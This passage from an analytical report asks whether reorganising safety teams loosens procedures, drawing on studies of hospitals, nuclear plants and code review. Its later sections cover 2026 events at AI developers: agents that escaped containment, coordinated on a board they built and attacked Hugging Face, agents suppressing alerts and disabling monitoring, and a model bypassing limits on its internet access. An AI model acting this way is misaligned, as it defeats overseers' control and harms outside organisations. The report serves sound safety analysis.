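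Newer studies make it hard to generalise about medicine. *Hospital acquisitions and 30-day mortality after acute myocardial infarction and stroke* found that in Germany, the 30-day death rate after a heart attack fell by 1.24 percentage points (95% interval 0.44 to 2.04) from a starting rate of 12.8% over the three years after a hospital changed hands. The acquired hospitals became more likely to run a catheterisation laboratory, where doctors can reopen a blocked artery, and they had more nursing per patient-day for the first two years. The researchers argue that healthier patients don't explain the result, because raw and risk-adjusted death rates moved together, but this comparison can only account for differences between patients that were recorded.

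Dixit, Philips and colleagues (2026), in *Private Equity Acquisition in Primary Care and Avoidable Hospitalizations*, found no clinically meaningful change in hospital admissions after private-equity firms bought American primary care practices, and a modest fall in emergency visits. The mix of patients at those practices did not change, but it did in a study of maternity care. Jiao (2025), in *The Impact of Private Equity Hospital Acquisitions on Maternal Health*, compared 66 bought hospitals with 290 others and found that the bought hospitals' share of births among patients on Medicaid, the public programme for people with low incomes, fell by 12%. A hospital that treats different people after a sale can have different results even if its staff work as before.

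### Why the results differ

Private-equity firms bought both the factories and the hospitals, so the type of owner cannot explain why injuries fell in one and harms rose in the other. The difference may be due to which jobs were cut. Cohn and colleagues found that employment fell mostly at workplaces with few injuries, which suggests that the new owners were cutting office staff. In hospitals, nurses often prevent falls and infections. Kannan and colleagues, quoted in Medical Economics' *What happens to patient care after private equity acquires a hospital*, note that private-equity owners have reduced staffing elsewhere and suggest that similar cuts may explain their results. The temporary increase in nursing at the German hospitals fits this explanation, though the new heart equipment alone could account for the improvement.

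The link between ownership and staffing is plausible but not settled. In *Patient Outcomes and Nurse Understaffing in For-Profit Hospitals*, McHugh, Lasater and colleagues (2026) still describe the mechanisms behind worse outcomes in for-profit hospitals as unclear.

A lapse also costs some owners more than others. A nuclear plant is expensive to build and cheap to run, so its owner loses a lot of money every day it is unexpectedly shut down. Hausman thinks this is why competitive owners improved maintenance, and that a utility that could pass its costs on to customers had less reason to. A patient's fall costs a hospital much less. Medicare cuts payments to hospitals that perform badly on these measures, but the penalty evidently did not prevent the rise.

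The incentive at nuclear plants depends on somebody being able to close them. Hausman says her finding relies heavily on a strong regulator and might not hold under weaker rules. An owner's liability for a catastrophe is limited, so profit alone gives too little reason to prevent one. The owner of a plant that is about to close may also decide that some repairs aren't worth making. Wolak and Taylor also credit the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which the industry set up to monitor its own plants, with creating strong incentives to reduce risk. Inspectors' skill seems to matter too. In *Regulation, Compliance, and Proximity*, Amore, Le Coq and Schwenen (2025) found that doubling an inspector's experience raised plant staff's emergency-training scores, though by only 0.3 percentage points.

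Finally, the organisations sold were not a random sample. Utilities sold their reactors after a general reform of electricity markets, which makes it less likely that they were selling off the dangerous ones. A private-equity firm picks its targets, and may prefer a badly managed factory because it sees easy improvements. Some of those improvements might have happened under any new management. Cohn and colleagues found similar injury trends in both groups before the buyouts, which reduces this concern, but they could not observe why the buyers chose those companies.

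These differences suggest that knowing who owns the invented AI team is much less useful than knowing who will lose money if an isolation check fails, who outside the division can stop a test, and whether the new owner will cut spending on the people who do the checks or on other staff.

### What an accident rate leaves out

Even a perfect comparison of accident rates would give only indirect evidence about procedures. Harm can fall because of a new machine while staff follow the old rules less carefully, or rise because patients are sicker while staff follow the rules better. The German hospitals may have saved lives by opening heart laboratories, but their death rates don't show whether nurses washed their hands more or less often.

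The hazards also differ. Most of the injuries in the buyout study were everyday ones such as sprains, falls and cuts, which managers see often enough to learn from. An owner who reduces these injuries may not have reduced the risk of an accident that happens once in a generation. Hausman acknowledges that she could not measure the risk of a nuclear catastrophe directly and had to assume that it rises and falls with the number of smaller events. Similarly, an AI developer that cut the number of minor errors in its testing could not be sure that it had made a model's escape less likely.

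Incident counts depend on people noticing and reporting incidents. Bizet, Bonev and Lévêque (2017), in *Are Older Nuclear Reactors Less Safe?*, had records of more than 19,000 safety events at French nuclear plants, but used only the types that plants always detect and declare, because managers can miss or withhold the others. Bizet (2017) found that monitoring by local bodies made plants follow the reporting rules more closely but did not change how carefully they operated. If a new owner persuades staff to report more, a plant can therefore look more dangerous while it becomes safer. Fuller recording could make the invented team's move look harmful in the same way.

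A few of these cases do include direct measures of strictness. Navy auditors counted expired certifications, which rose in a fleet that had not changed hands. Safety inspectors recorded violations during unannounced factory visits, and these fell in companies that had changed hands. Both measures are better guides to strictness than the number of accidents, but neither shows how often people skipped required steps on ordinary days. Most hazardous industries record that only on paper forms, if at all.

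## What do studies of software teams show?

When a programmer changes a program, the company's systems record who made the change, when, and usually who checked it. Researchers can match these records with staff directories and with the faults customers later report, so they can compare thousands of software components instead of reconstructing one accident.

### Predicting which parts of Windows would fail

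In *The Influence of Organizational Structure on Software Quality*, Nagappan, Murphy and Basili (2008) examined whether Microsoft's organisation chart could predict which parts of its Windows Vista operating system would fail. Vista had more than 50 million lines of source code, compiled into 3,404 separate files called binaries. For each binary, the researchers counted the failures in the six months after release and calculated eight measures of the organisation that developed it.

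| Measure | What it counts | Expected to be better if |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers | People who changed the binary and still worked at the company | Low |
| Former engineers | People who changed it and had left by the release date | Low |
| Edits | Times anyone changed its source code | Low |
| Depth of ownership | How far down the management tree one finds the owner, whose staff made more than 75% of the edits | Deep |
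| Owner's share of the organisation | Percentage of the larger organisation that reports to the owner | Low |
| Organisation's share of the edits | Percentage of edits that came from the owner's organisation | High |
| Owner's share of the engineers | Percentage of the people editing the binary who report to the owner | High |
| Organisations involved | Organisations that each made more than 10% of the edits | Low |

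They then used logistic regression, which combines the measures into a weighted sum and converts it into a probability of failure. They estimated the weights from a random two-thirds of the binaries, tested the model on the rest, and repeated this fifty times. On average, 87% of the binaries that the model flagged were failure-prone, and it flagged 84% of all the failure-prone ones. Models that used only information about the code did worse. The same two figures were 79% and 80% for a model based on how much the code had changed, and 84% and 54% for one based on how thoroughly engineers had tested it.

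The organisational model and the model of code changes both include the number of edits, so the comparison doesn't fully separate them. All eight measures contributed to the prediction, so the result doesn't show that departures, or any other single measure, explains the model's accuracy. None of the eight counts reorganisations, so a team that had just moved could have the same scores as one that had kept the same manager for five years.

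A measure that predicts defects well may also be a symptom of trouble in the code. *Change Bursts as Defect Predictors* (2010) found that bursts of repeated changes to the same component predicted Vista's defects better than organisational structure did, with both scores well above 90%. Programmers probably change a component repeatedly because it is giving them trouble. Trouble could also raise several of the organisational measures, as engineers from other departments come to help.

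Managers may likewise reorganise the teams whose components are already failing. Suppose 20 of a product's 100 components are badly designed, and that 60% of these fail, compared with 10% of the rest, whichever team looks after them. If managers reorganise the teams behind half of the bad components and a tenth of the others, about 38% of the components with reorganised teams will fail, compared with 16% of those whose teams stayed the same, even though the reorganisation had no effect. A manager could still use a model like the one for Vista to decide where to test, but couldn't infer from it that organising the teams differently would have prevented the failures.

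Bird, Nagappan and colleagues (2011) found that components of Windows Vista and Windows 7 tended to fail more often when many people had each made only a small share of the changes. Occasional contributors may not know the code well enough to change it safely. The pattern could also arise because complicated components both need more contributors and fail more often.

### When people leave and others take over

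Audris Mockus, a researcher at the telecommunications company Avaya, came closer to measuring reorganisation in a 2010 study of a large software project, which Aranda (2011) reviews in *Organizational Volatility and Its Effects on Software*. Customers were more likely to report defects in code close to an organisational change and in code whose developers had recently left. Newcomers had no such effect, which Aranda suggests may be because they start with simple tasks. The main cause of defects was the technical complexity of the code, but according to Aranda the measures of organisational change explained over 20% of the variation in how fault-prone the code was.

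A later study of Google's Chrome browser, *Organizational Volatility and Post-release Defects* (Donadelli, Zhu and Rigby, 2015), found the opposite. After applying Mockus's model and adjusting for the number of people who shared ownership of the code, it found that both departures and arrivals were associated with fewer defects. Donadelli and colleagues point out that Avaya had been experimenting with outsourcing and that layoffs were common there at the time. Someone who is laid off may have little time or desire to explain the code to a successor, whereas someone who changes projects voluntarily can still answer questions. That would explain the difference, though neither study tested it. Two projects with opposite results are not enough to establish a general effect of turnover on quality.

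In *Succession*, Mockus (2009) also studied what happens when code passes to a new developer, comparing 1,012 pairs in which one developer had worked on some code and another later took it over. He inferred who had succeeded whom from the order in which people changed the same files, and checked the method against ten handovers he had identified through interviews. His best measure ranked the real predecessor about ninth on average among roughly 150 candidates, so some of the 1,012 pairs are probably wrong.

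Mockus defined productivity as the number of changes a developer made each month, and divided the successor's figure by the predecessor's. Moving work offshore roughly halved this ratio compared with other handovers (95% interval 0.42 to 0.67 times). The ratio on the largest products was about a third of that on the smallest. It also fell when one person handed over to many successors. He had expected handovers to improve as the company gained experience, but found no significant change over time.

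These figures measure speed, as Weber and Camerer's merger experiment did, so they don't show whether the successors made more mistakes. But a team that works more slowly may skip steps. If the invented team's new isolation checkers worked at half their predecessors' pace, the year's 400 checks would take about 533 hours instead of 267. A division that had set aside seven weeks for checking would have to find seven more or leave out half of the checks.

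### Code review under a doubled workload

Defects are only indirect evidence about procedures, but researchers can also observe code review, a strict procedure in which a second person examines each proposed change before it is added to the main program. This is the same kind of rule as the isolation check, and the records usually show whether anybody followed it.

McIntosh, Kamei and colleagues (2014) measured code review in two ways in three open-source projects, Qt, VTK and ITK. Coverage is the share of changes that somebody reviewed, and participation is how actively reviewers took part, for example by discussing the change. Components with low coverage or low participation tended to have more defects after release, so counting sign-offs isn't enough to assess review.

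*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracked both coverage and comments at a software company whose reviewers came under growing pressure. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double their productivity within a year, measured by the number of changes merged into the main program per engineer. The records covered 802 developers and 196,212 proposed changes between January 2024 and April 2026.

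In the last month, active developers wrote an average of 44.3 changes each, 2.09 times as many as in early 2025. The company's total output of changes had grown 3.1-fold but its pool of reviewers only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many changes to handle. Review altered as follows:

- The share of changes that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%.
- The share on which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%.
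- The share that people approved without comment stayed at about 50%.
- The share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%.

For every 100 changes in the earlier period, there were about 310 in the later one. People reviewed roughly 211 of these, up from 89, but the number that no human reviewed rose from 11 to about 99. The procedure had loosened even though people reviewed more changes, because it covered a smaller share of them.

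A structural cause can explain this without a reorganisation, because the reviewers had less time for each change. They seem to have adapted as Rasmussen's account of workload would predict. The median reviewer still commented on about three changes a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment. The growing number of silent approvals looks like drift, but some of the loosening was deliberate, as the company began sending some changes through AI review and automatic approval late in the period.

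Despite the missing reviews, the share of changes that were eventually merged fell only from 91% to 85%, and the share that reversed an earlier change fell slightly. After an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature. One could conclude that many of the old reviews had been redundant.

He and colleagues are more cautious. They found no sudden drop in quality, but they don't rule out a slower one. They note that the merge rate means little once review has become more lenient or automated, and that counting reversals misses faults nobody has noticed yet. If the total number of changes grows quickly, reversals can also become more numerous without making up a larger share of changes.

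The records also don't show how strict the human reviews were. A reviewer may read a change carefully and leave no comment, or comment on spelling and miss a serious fault. The AI tools may have caught some of the faults that people used to catch. Planting faults in some changes would have shown how well the reviewers and the AI tools each detected them.

He and colleagues used a difference-in-differences comparison to estimate how much AI raised output, but they had no such comparison for the decline in review. That decline is a single trend across one company, so they can't separate the effects of the target, the AI tools and the company's growth. Among changes by the same author in the same month, AI-written ones were about as likely to get a human review as the others, so the decline doesn't seem to come from reviewers trusting AI-written code more.

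### Who stops getting reviewed

Averages from other organisations also need careful interpretation. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source code from 224 organisations, 179 of them prominent AI developers. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no sign of AI use, and this rate stayed steady from early 2024. The rate for AI-written changes was typically lower, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. But the gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, which suggests a few very active people produced it.

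The decline was much steeper among contributors the paper calls "fleet operators", a name that suggests they each run many AI agents at once. Their work was already reviewed less than other contributors' in early 2024, before the researchers could detect any AI-written changes. Their review rate was about 50% then, and it later dropped below 30%. A company that looked only at its overall rate could conclude that everyone had become slightly laxer, when most people were as strict as before.

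*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most open-source changes that people made with AI were closed without explicit review. A closed change may have been rejected, so this doesn't show that most of the code went into use unchecked. The paper also found that developers with little or no previous ownership of the code they were changing took longer than core members to get changes through without AI, but got them through faster and with less scrutiny when they used it. If the same happened in a safety team after a move, the people who knew the work least would have their changes checked least.

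A company could use the same records for a difference-in-differences study of its own reorganisations, with coverage and comment rates as the outcomes. The study would need to allow for changes in workload, since He and colleagues' case shows how much review can decline even when nobody has moved.

### Handing over a running service

Many software services run day and night, and somebody has to respond when they fail. The engineers who built a service often do this at first, then hand the job to a specialist operations team. *Site Reliability Engineering* (2016), a book by Google engineers, describes a formal version of this handover.

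The operations team first reviews whether the service is ready to hand over. They check what it depends on, whether alarms will reveal a fault, what to do in an emergency, and how the developers release changes. The developers fix any weaknesses found and train the operations team. They then hand over responsibility in stages, so the operations team has a trial period while the developers are still available to help. If the service later causes more trouble than the operations team can handle, the team can send some of the work back to the developers until they have fixed the causes.

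Each step addresses a way that a move can loosen a procedure. The review makes people write down tasks that neither side had listed, and the trial brings out unwritten knowledge before the people who have it move on. The developers have a reason to be honest about the service's faults because the work can be returned to them.

For the invented team, the receiving division would run some isolation checks alongside the old checkers and compare their findings. It would accept the job only after its own people had caught the same faults as the old checkers. But if the company has closed the old team or laid off its staff, the new division has nobody to return the job to and has to keep it even if the trial goes badly.

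The evidence for this procedure is mostly engineers' experience. The book's account of Google shows how a handover works, but it comes from the people who designed the procedure, at a company that could afford large operations teams. Like the Berkeley studies of aircraft carriers, it describes an organisation with a good reputation and can't show how much of that organisation's reliability came from the handovers. Mockus found that successors were often much slower than the people they replaced, which makes it more plausible that a trial period would help, but he didn't compare handovers with and without one.

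A company with many services to transfer could test the effect of a full review and trial by choosing at random which services get them, then comparing outages and how long they took to fix over the next year. It should also record how many services the new teams refuse or send back, because if they never refuse one, the review may have become a formality.

### From common bugs to rare escapes

Safety teams can't copy the Vista study directly. Nagappan and colleagues had thousands of binaries and enough failures to estimate eight weights. The invented team would wait about nine years on average for a single escape, even if it checked only half its tests, and the company would probably reorganise it again before then.

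Coverage is much easier to carry over, because every test adds evidence whether or not anything goes wrong. Suppose the team's coverage fell from 89% to 68%, as it did in He and colleagues' company. Of 30 tests, or about a month's work, about 20 would be expected to get a second check, down from about 27. If coverage were still 89%, the chance of seeing 20 or fewer would be about 1 in 1,000, so a month's records would be enough to reveal the drop.

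The decline in code review is weaker evidence about how safety staff would behave under similar pressure. A company can usually reverse a bad change to its software, so it may be reasonable to review less and repair more. It can't reliably undo an escape, and people who understand this may defend the isolation check more firmly than programmers defend code review. But programmers hear from customers when they miss a bug, while someone who misses a fault in an isolation check usually hears nothing and so has fewer chances to learn from the mistake.

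Because the results from Avaya and Chrome conflict, it is also unwise to judge a safety team by how many people have left. It would be more useful to ask whether they left in a layoff, whether they had time to work alongside their successors, and whether the successors can still call them.

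## What has happened when AI developers reorganised their own safety teams?

AI developers presumably keep safety-test records as detailed as code-review logs, but they rarely publish them. Outsiders learn about reorganisations from leaked memos, resignation letters, spokespeople's denials and, since November 2026, a lawsuit. These sources usually show which team moved and who objected, but seldom whether anyone checked fewer tests afterwards.

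### Three teams that OpenAI closed

In 2023 OpenAI announced a Superalignment team to find ways of controlling AI far more capable than people, and promised it 20% of the company's computing power. OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024 after its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned. It dissolved its AGI Readiness team in October 2024, when that team's leader, Miles Brundage, resigned. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, would match people at most kinds of work.) In February 2026 OpenAI closed a third team, Mission Alignment, after 16 months, and gave its leader, Joshua Achiam, the new title of chief futurist. TNW's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* lists all three closures and describes Mission Alignment as Superalignment's successor.

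The best-known critics were former employees. Leike, who resigned from OpenAI, said the company had prioritised "shiny products" over safety and that its safety culture had suffered "over the past years" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024). Brundage wrote that neither OpenAI nor any of its rivals was ready for AGI, and said he left partly because of limits on what he could publish. By August 2024, Fortune (2024) had named eight other researchers who had left since the spring.

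If Leike is right about the timing, the decline began while his team still existed, so closing the team cannot have started it. According to Obsolete, a newsletter about AI and politics, Fortune found that the Superalignment team never received the computing power OpenAI had promised, so the company had also fallen short of its commitment to the team before closing it. Leike isn't a neutral witness, since he led the team that was short of computing power, but his account suggests that OpenAI's priorities changed before it reorganised.

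As far as outsiders know, none of the three teams was responsible for a check that a model had to pass before release. Superalignment did long-term research, so losing it could leave OpenAI less able to control its models in five years without changing any of the tests the company was running at the time.

### A reorganisation that came with a new rulebook

The Preparedness team did have responsibility for such checks, and OpenAI had reorganised it once before the disputed events of 2026. In April 2025 Obsolete reported that the team's head, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, had left the post three weeks earlier to become, in his words, an intern on a healthcare team. OpenAI's spokesperson said the company had put all safety governance under the Safety Advisory Group, chaired by Sandhini Agarwal, and that several teams now shared the work on testing and safeguards. On the same day, OpenAI published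 the second version of its Preparedness Framework.

The new version explained more fully who makes decisions, but it dropped OpenAI's earlier promise to test versions of its models that it had deliberately trained further in dangerous subjects such as bioengineering. Such tests give a better idea of what someone determined to misuse a model could do with it. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, was happy overall to see an update but accused the company of "quietly reducing its safety commitments".

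The reorganisation and the weaker text came at the same time, but the reorganisation probably did not cause the change in the text. The spokesperson said Candela had been closely involved in preparing the new framework, so the drafting began before he left. Newcomers are therefore unlikely to have thrown out a rule they had inherited and didn't understand. More likely, the company's leaders wanted both changes.

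There were also signs that practice was loosening. The Financial Times had reported a week earlier that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing from months to days. OpenAI replied that its practices were still rigorous and suggested that the newspaper's description was unfair. It also released a model called GPT-4.1 without a safety report, saying that it was not a "frontier" model. But OpenAI had also released a research tool weeks before publishing the tool's safety report, in which it classed the tool as a frontier model.

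Shorter tests are not necessarily worse, and none of these accounts shows how many dangerous capabilities the testers found or missed. One former employee's remark to Obsolete suggests that even insiders had trouble telling whether the company had kept its promises: "I could never really tell what we had promised, if we had done it".

### The summer of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI put its safety and research teams under one leader. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026), Wired reported the change on 10 July, based on a memo by Mark Chen, the chief research officer. Safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, the new vice-president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, who had run safety systems for two years, was leaving, and Saachi Jain became interim head. Achiam had resigned four days earlier, according to Gizmodo. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior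 execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) reported that Agarwal also left in July. Her term as chair of the advisory group may have ended by then.

Chen argued that the merger would give safety staff an earlier and more direct say in decisions about models and launches. Critics replied that a safety team inside research has less independence and less power to delay a product. Both could be right, because Glaese's staff may hear about a dangerous design sooner but find it harder to object. Neither side cited a change to the rules for testing or approving models.

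The second change that summer was the disputed break-up of the Preparedness team, which the Financial Times dated to the end of July. OpenAI denied the break-up to TNW and to ETV Bharat (*OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team*, 2026), saying that it had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI that improves itself, all reporting to Jain.

Both sides agree that the work is divided by subject among senior staff, so they disagree partly about what counts as a team. In April 2025, OpenAI had already described the work as spread across several teams. Dylan Scandinaro, whom OpenAI had hired from Anthropic in February to run Preparedness, moved to studying AI that improves itself. Nobody appears to have lost their job, so staff who moved should still be able to answer their successors' questions.

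OpenAI's agents, which are AI models that act on their own over many steps, attacked Hugging Face between the two changes. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* reports that about 1,200 agents had been sharing information on a message board they had built, and that about 700 joined the attack.

The main events of the year at OpenAI, in order, are these:

- February: OpenAI closes the Mission Alignment team.
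- 10 July: Wired reports that safety is merging into research.
- 11–13 July: OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face.
- 21 July: OpenAI announces that its agents were responsible.
- End of July: OpenAI breaks up the Preparedness team, according to the Financial Times.
- 7 August: OpenAI says it cannot rule out that its next model, GPT-6 Astra, has reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, and pauses some of the work on it.
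- 1 September: OpenAI rates Astra Critical, two days before it begins to release the model.

The dates of the attack come from OpenAI's technical report, and the date of the announcement comes from the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Reuters reported the August statement, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives the September rating.

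### What the order of events rules out

If OpenAI did break up the Preparedness team at the end of July, the breakup cannot have caused an attack that ended more than two weeks earlier.

It is harder to say whether the merger played a part, because Wired reported it the day before the attack and staff may have known about it earlier. But there were containment problems well before July. TNW says the breakout ran for months before anyone caught it. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, which no court has yet tested, alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs of escape in the weeks before the attack. It also describes a June incident involving Australian government websites, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. If these accounts are right, the merger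 did not create the weakness, but it could still have distracted the people who might have noticed it, since a reorganisation can disrupt work before it officially begins.

The attack cannot have prompted the merger either. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later. The break-up of Preparedness could in principle have been a response to the attack, but OpenAI describes the reorganisation as streamlining. TNW links it to the company's plan to go public and to chief executive Sam Altman telling staff to cut back on "side quests".

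The closures of 2024, the reorganisation of 2025 and the closure of Mission Alignment all came early enough to have contributed. To show that any of them did, someone would have to identify a task that a closed team had done and nobody took over, such as inspecting test environments or reading the alerts from them. The Nimrod inquiry found such tasks by asking at the air stations. Nobody has published anything similar about OpenAI.

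Models from Anthropic and Meta also hacked into other companies' servers that summer, according to Blueprint for Free Speech, and OpenAI's spokesperson told the Associated Press that every major laboratory has identified the problem. A failure that several companies share probably has a shared cause, such as models improving faster than the barriers around them, rather than one company's reorganisation. The comparison is rough because nobody has counted incidents at the three companies in the same way, and Anthropic and Meta may have reorganised too.

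### Was the rule still binding in August?

Reuters reported that in August OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its strengthened controls. The Preparedness Framework requires roughly this for a Critical model in development. OpenAI says it also stopped one kind of training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. OpenAI therefore still had the authority to stop work after both the merger and the reported break-up.

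The pause doesn't show that the procedure constrained OpenAI, because the company might have paused without it. Its agents had just attacked another company, members of Congress were demanding answers, and it was preparing to sell shares. Suppose a company with a sound procedure would pause 95% of the time in that situation, and one with a weakened procedure would pause 70% of the time because of the outside pressure. An observer who had thought the procedure equally likely to be sound or weakened should then be only about 58% confident, after seeing the pause, that it was sound.

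The pause would mean more if the Safety Advisory Group had recommended it and the leadership had reluctantly accepted, but OpenAI hasn't said who made the decision. Releasing Astra two days after its Critical rating doesn't show that OpenAI ignored its rule, because the framework allows the release of a Critical model if the safeguards are adequate. The question is who judged the safeguards and how strictly.

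TNW suggests watching whether OpenAI announces its next pause itself or somebody else discovers the problem first. Globes' *בכיר נוסף עוזב את OpenAI ומזהיר* reports that, after the summer, a model in training got around the limits on its internet access. The monitoring system was supposed to shut the model off automatically but only alerted staff. OpenAI disclosed this itself, which passes TNW's test for openness, but an important safeguard had failed after the company had tightened its security in response to Hugging Face.

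### Google's move out of DeepMind

Google's reorganisation moved its team much further within the company than OpenAI's merger did. About 90 risk specialists were to move from DeepMind in early September 2026 to global affairs, the division that also handles Google's lobbying. According to Blueprint for Free Speech, citing a Wall Street Journal report, the specialists tested models for nuclear, biological and chemical risks and studied how chatbots affect people psychologically.

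Some staff feared they would see less of the Gemini developers' work and so not know which questions to ask. Others were alarmed enough to request transfers to research teams that were staying in DeepMind, and Google refused. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) also reports concern about the team's independence and its ability to spot cybersecurity threats in new models. Google said bringing its responsibility teams closer together would strengthen their influence on the safety of its models and products.

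Safety testers who move away from developers would normally gain independence but lose information. Google's staff worried about losing both. The new division doesn't build models, but its job includes presenting the company favourably to governments, so its managers may care how a worrying result is worded. This pressure would differ from that of a launch deadline and would affect the reports more than the tests.

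In one respect this is a better case for study than OpenAI's. Google moved the team as part of a wider integration of DeepMind with the rest of the company, so it probably didn't choose the team because its tests were going badly. The staff also made their predictions before the move, and Google could check them by recording how many days before launch the team receives each model, how often developers refuse it access, and how much its reports change after policy staff read them. Google kept the team's knowledge in one place for now by refusing the transfers, but people who wanted to stay in DeepMind may now look for jobs elsewhere.

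No testing procedure is known to have changed with the move. People who know the work have reasonable fears about its effects, but these are still predictions.

### Anthropic's open change

Anthropic, by contrast, is known to have changed its safety procedures, but it is not certain that it reorganised its safety teams. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a rewrite from February 2026, withdrew its earlier commitment to pause if its safeguards were not ready.

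Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that Mrinank Sharma, the head of Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, resigned that month with a letter warning that "the world is in peril". He gave no specific reason but wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it is to let values govern actions. He did not connect his departure with the new policy in the letter, and it is unclear whether Anthropic moved any safety team at the time.

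Anthropic weakened a major commitment by openly rewriting it, for reasons that did not depend on its reporting lines. Someone who watched only for reorganisations would have missed one of the largest changes of the year. But publishing a change doesn't by itself make it easy to notice. Adler noticed that a promise was missing from OpenAI's 2025 framework because he knew the old version well.

### Three dismissals

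Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. According to The Indian Express (2026), all three had played key roles in investigating the Hugging Face attack. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR, which carried out an outside investigation of the attack.

Korbak says OpenAI told him it was dismissing him for the way he communicated with METR, but gave him no details and nothing in writing. He says communicating with METR was his job, and he believes the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni says OpenAI told him he talked too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation that he had leaked company secrets, which he denies.

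Wang says OpenAI accused her of opening an executive's email, according to the Financial Express's summary of her account. She says the company had given her access for recruiting and had not acted on her request to remove it. By her account, she opened a sensitive message by mistake and told the executive immediately.

OpenAI replied on 9 October that a thorough investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". It said the breach of trust went beyond what the three had described in a public letter, and that it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. It did not say what the further breach was, so outsiders cannot tell which account is right.

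The two sides disagree about whether the rules were clear. The researchers say in their letter that OpenAI was making up its policies as the investigation went along, and that Balesni removed sensitive details from documents and checked with his managers before sharing them. If so, either staff had been following a looser norm than the written rule, or no rule had yet been written, and OpenAI then enforced a stricter one without warning. If OpenAI is right, three people broke a rule they knew about. Both accounts could be partly true, since a policy that seems clear to the lawyers who wrote it may be unclear to engineers during an emergency.

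Whatever OpenAI's motive, the dismissals could weaken safety work if the remaining staff stop telling outsiders what they find. According to the letter, the writers' former colleagues are now afraid to speak. This is second-hand evidence from people with a grievance, although they are well placed to hear about such fears. OpenAI announced its embedded assessors the following month. That counts against Korbak's fear that it would retreat from outside review, but does not show how freely its staff will talk to the assessors.

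The dismissals also removed people who knew a lot about how the agents had escaped. Korbak says a guard took his badge and walked him out of the building, which would have left no time for a handover. The dismissals were more like Avaya's layoffs than the voluntary moves at Chrome, and departures at Avaya were associated with more defects.

### Two claims about OpenAI's culture

David Robinson resigned from OpenAI in October and explained why in an essay for The Atlantic, "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken". Headlines accurately called him a safety leader, though he was not the head of safety. According to Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*, he worked on safety transparency and led the writing of the reports that accompany major launches. The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* adds that he oversaw these reports for 12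 launches and helped to draft the Preparedness Framework. These roles gave him a good view of what OpenAI promised and published, though not necessarily of every test environment.

Robinson objects to what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, which means releasing a system, finding out what goes wrong and improving the safeguards. He thinks this approach guarantees occasional failures, which will become more serious as models improve. He wants AI companies to learn from nuclear power and aviation, where engineers add layers of protection so that one mistake doesn't cause a disaster. One of his examples is the monitor that raised the alarm but let the model keep running. OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down.

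Robinson argues that the same level of care has become inadequate because the models are more dangerous. This is neither norm drift nor an effect of reorganisation. OpenAI has long favoured learning from release, and his argument does not require its staff to have been stricter three years ago. If he is right, a safety team could follow every procedure exactly as it did in 2023 and still take much greater risks.

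In a complaint filed on 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, calls the Hugging Face attack the predictable result of a culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. He alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards were too weak. He also says OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

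IBTimes UK notes that no court has ruled on these allegations. The figure of 80 comes from OpenAI's own reporting and is not a count of confirmed cyberattacks. Bonta is suing under laws against unfair business practices and public nuisance, so he has a reason to stress any gap between what OpenAI promised and what it did. OpenAI told the Associated Press that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem the whole industry shares, and that it has published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards since July.

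If the case reaches trial, internal messages and test logs could show when staff first saw signs of escape and how they responded, which would help to distinguish between the explanations. The cause would be structural if alerts went to a team that no longer existed, but it would clearly be normalised deviance if staff read the alerts and dismissed them because no harm had followed earlier ones.

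The complaint contains evidence for Robinson's point. According to the Associated Press, Bonta cites OpenAI's report in early October that agents working inside the company could suppress alerts and turn off monitoring. A month later, OpenAI published research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. Monitoring can therefore weaken even if the people who run it are as careful as before.

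### Which of the four outcomes fits?

Changes to safety procedures are easiest to establish when a developer openly rewrites its rules. Anthropic's policy of February 2026 is the clearest example. OpenAI's framework of April 2025 is another, although critics had to discover for themselves that a promise had been left out. Only OpenAI's rewrite is known to have accompanied a reorganisation. Rules have also become stricter. Mint's *Trouble mounts for OpenAI* reports that on 16 September 2026 OpenAI published a framework for disclosing incidents, promising to err on the side of openness even when it was unsure whether an incident mattered. The company has also promised more isolated test environments, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*.

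There is less evidence that people skipped rules whose wording stayed the same. The late safety report on the research tool is a small, documented example. Superalignment never received the computing power it was promised, which is related but isn't a skipped check. California's allegation that OpenAI ignored its internal policies would be the most serious example if the state can prove it, but the lapses may have begun before the July reorganisations.

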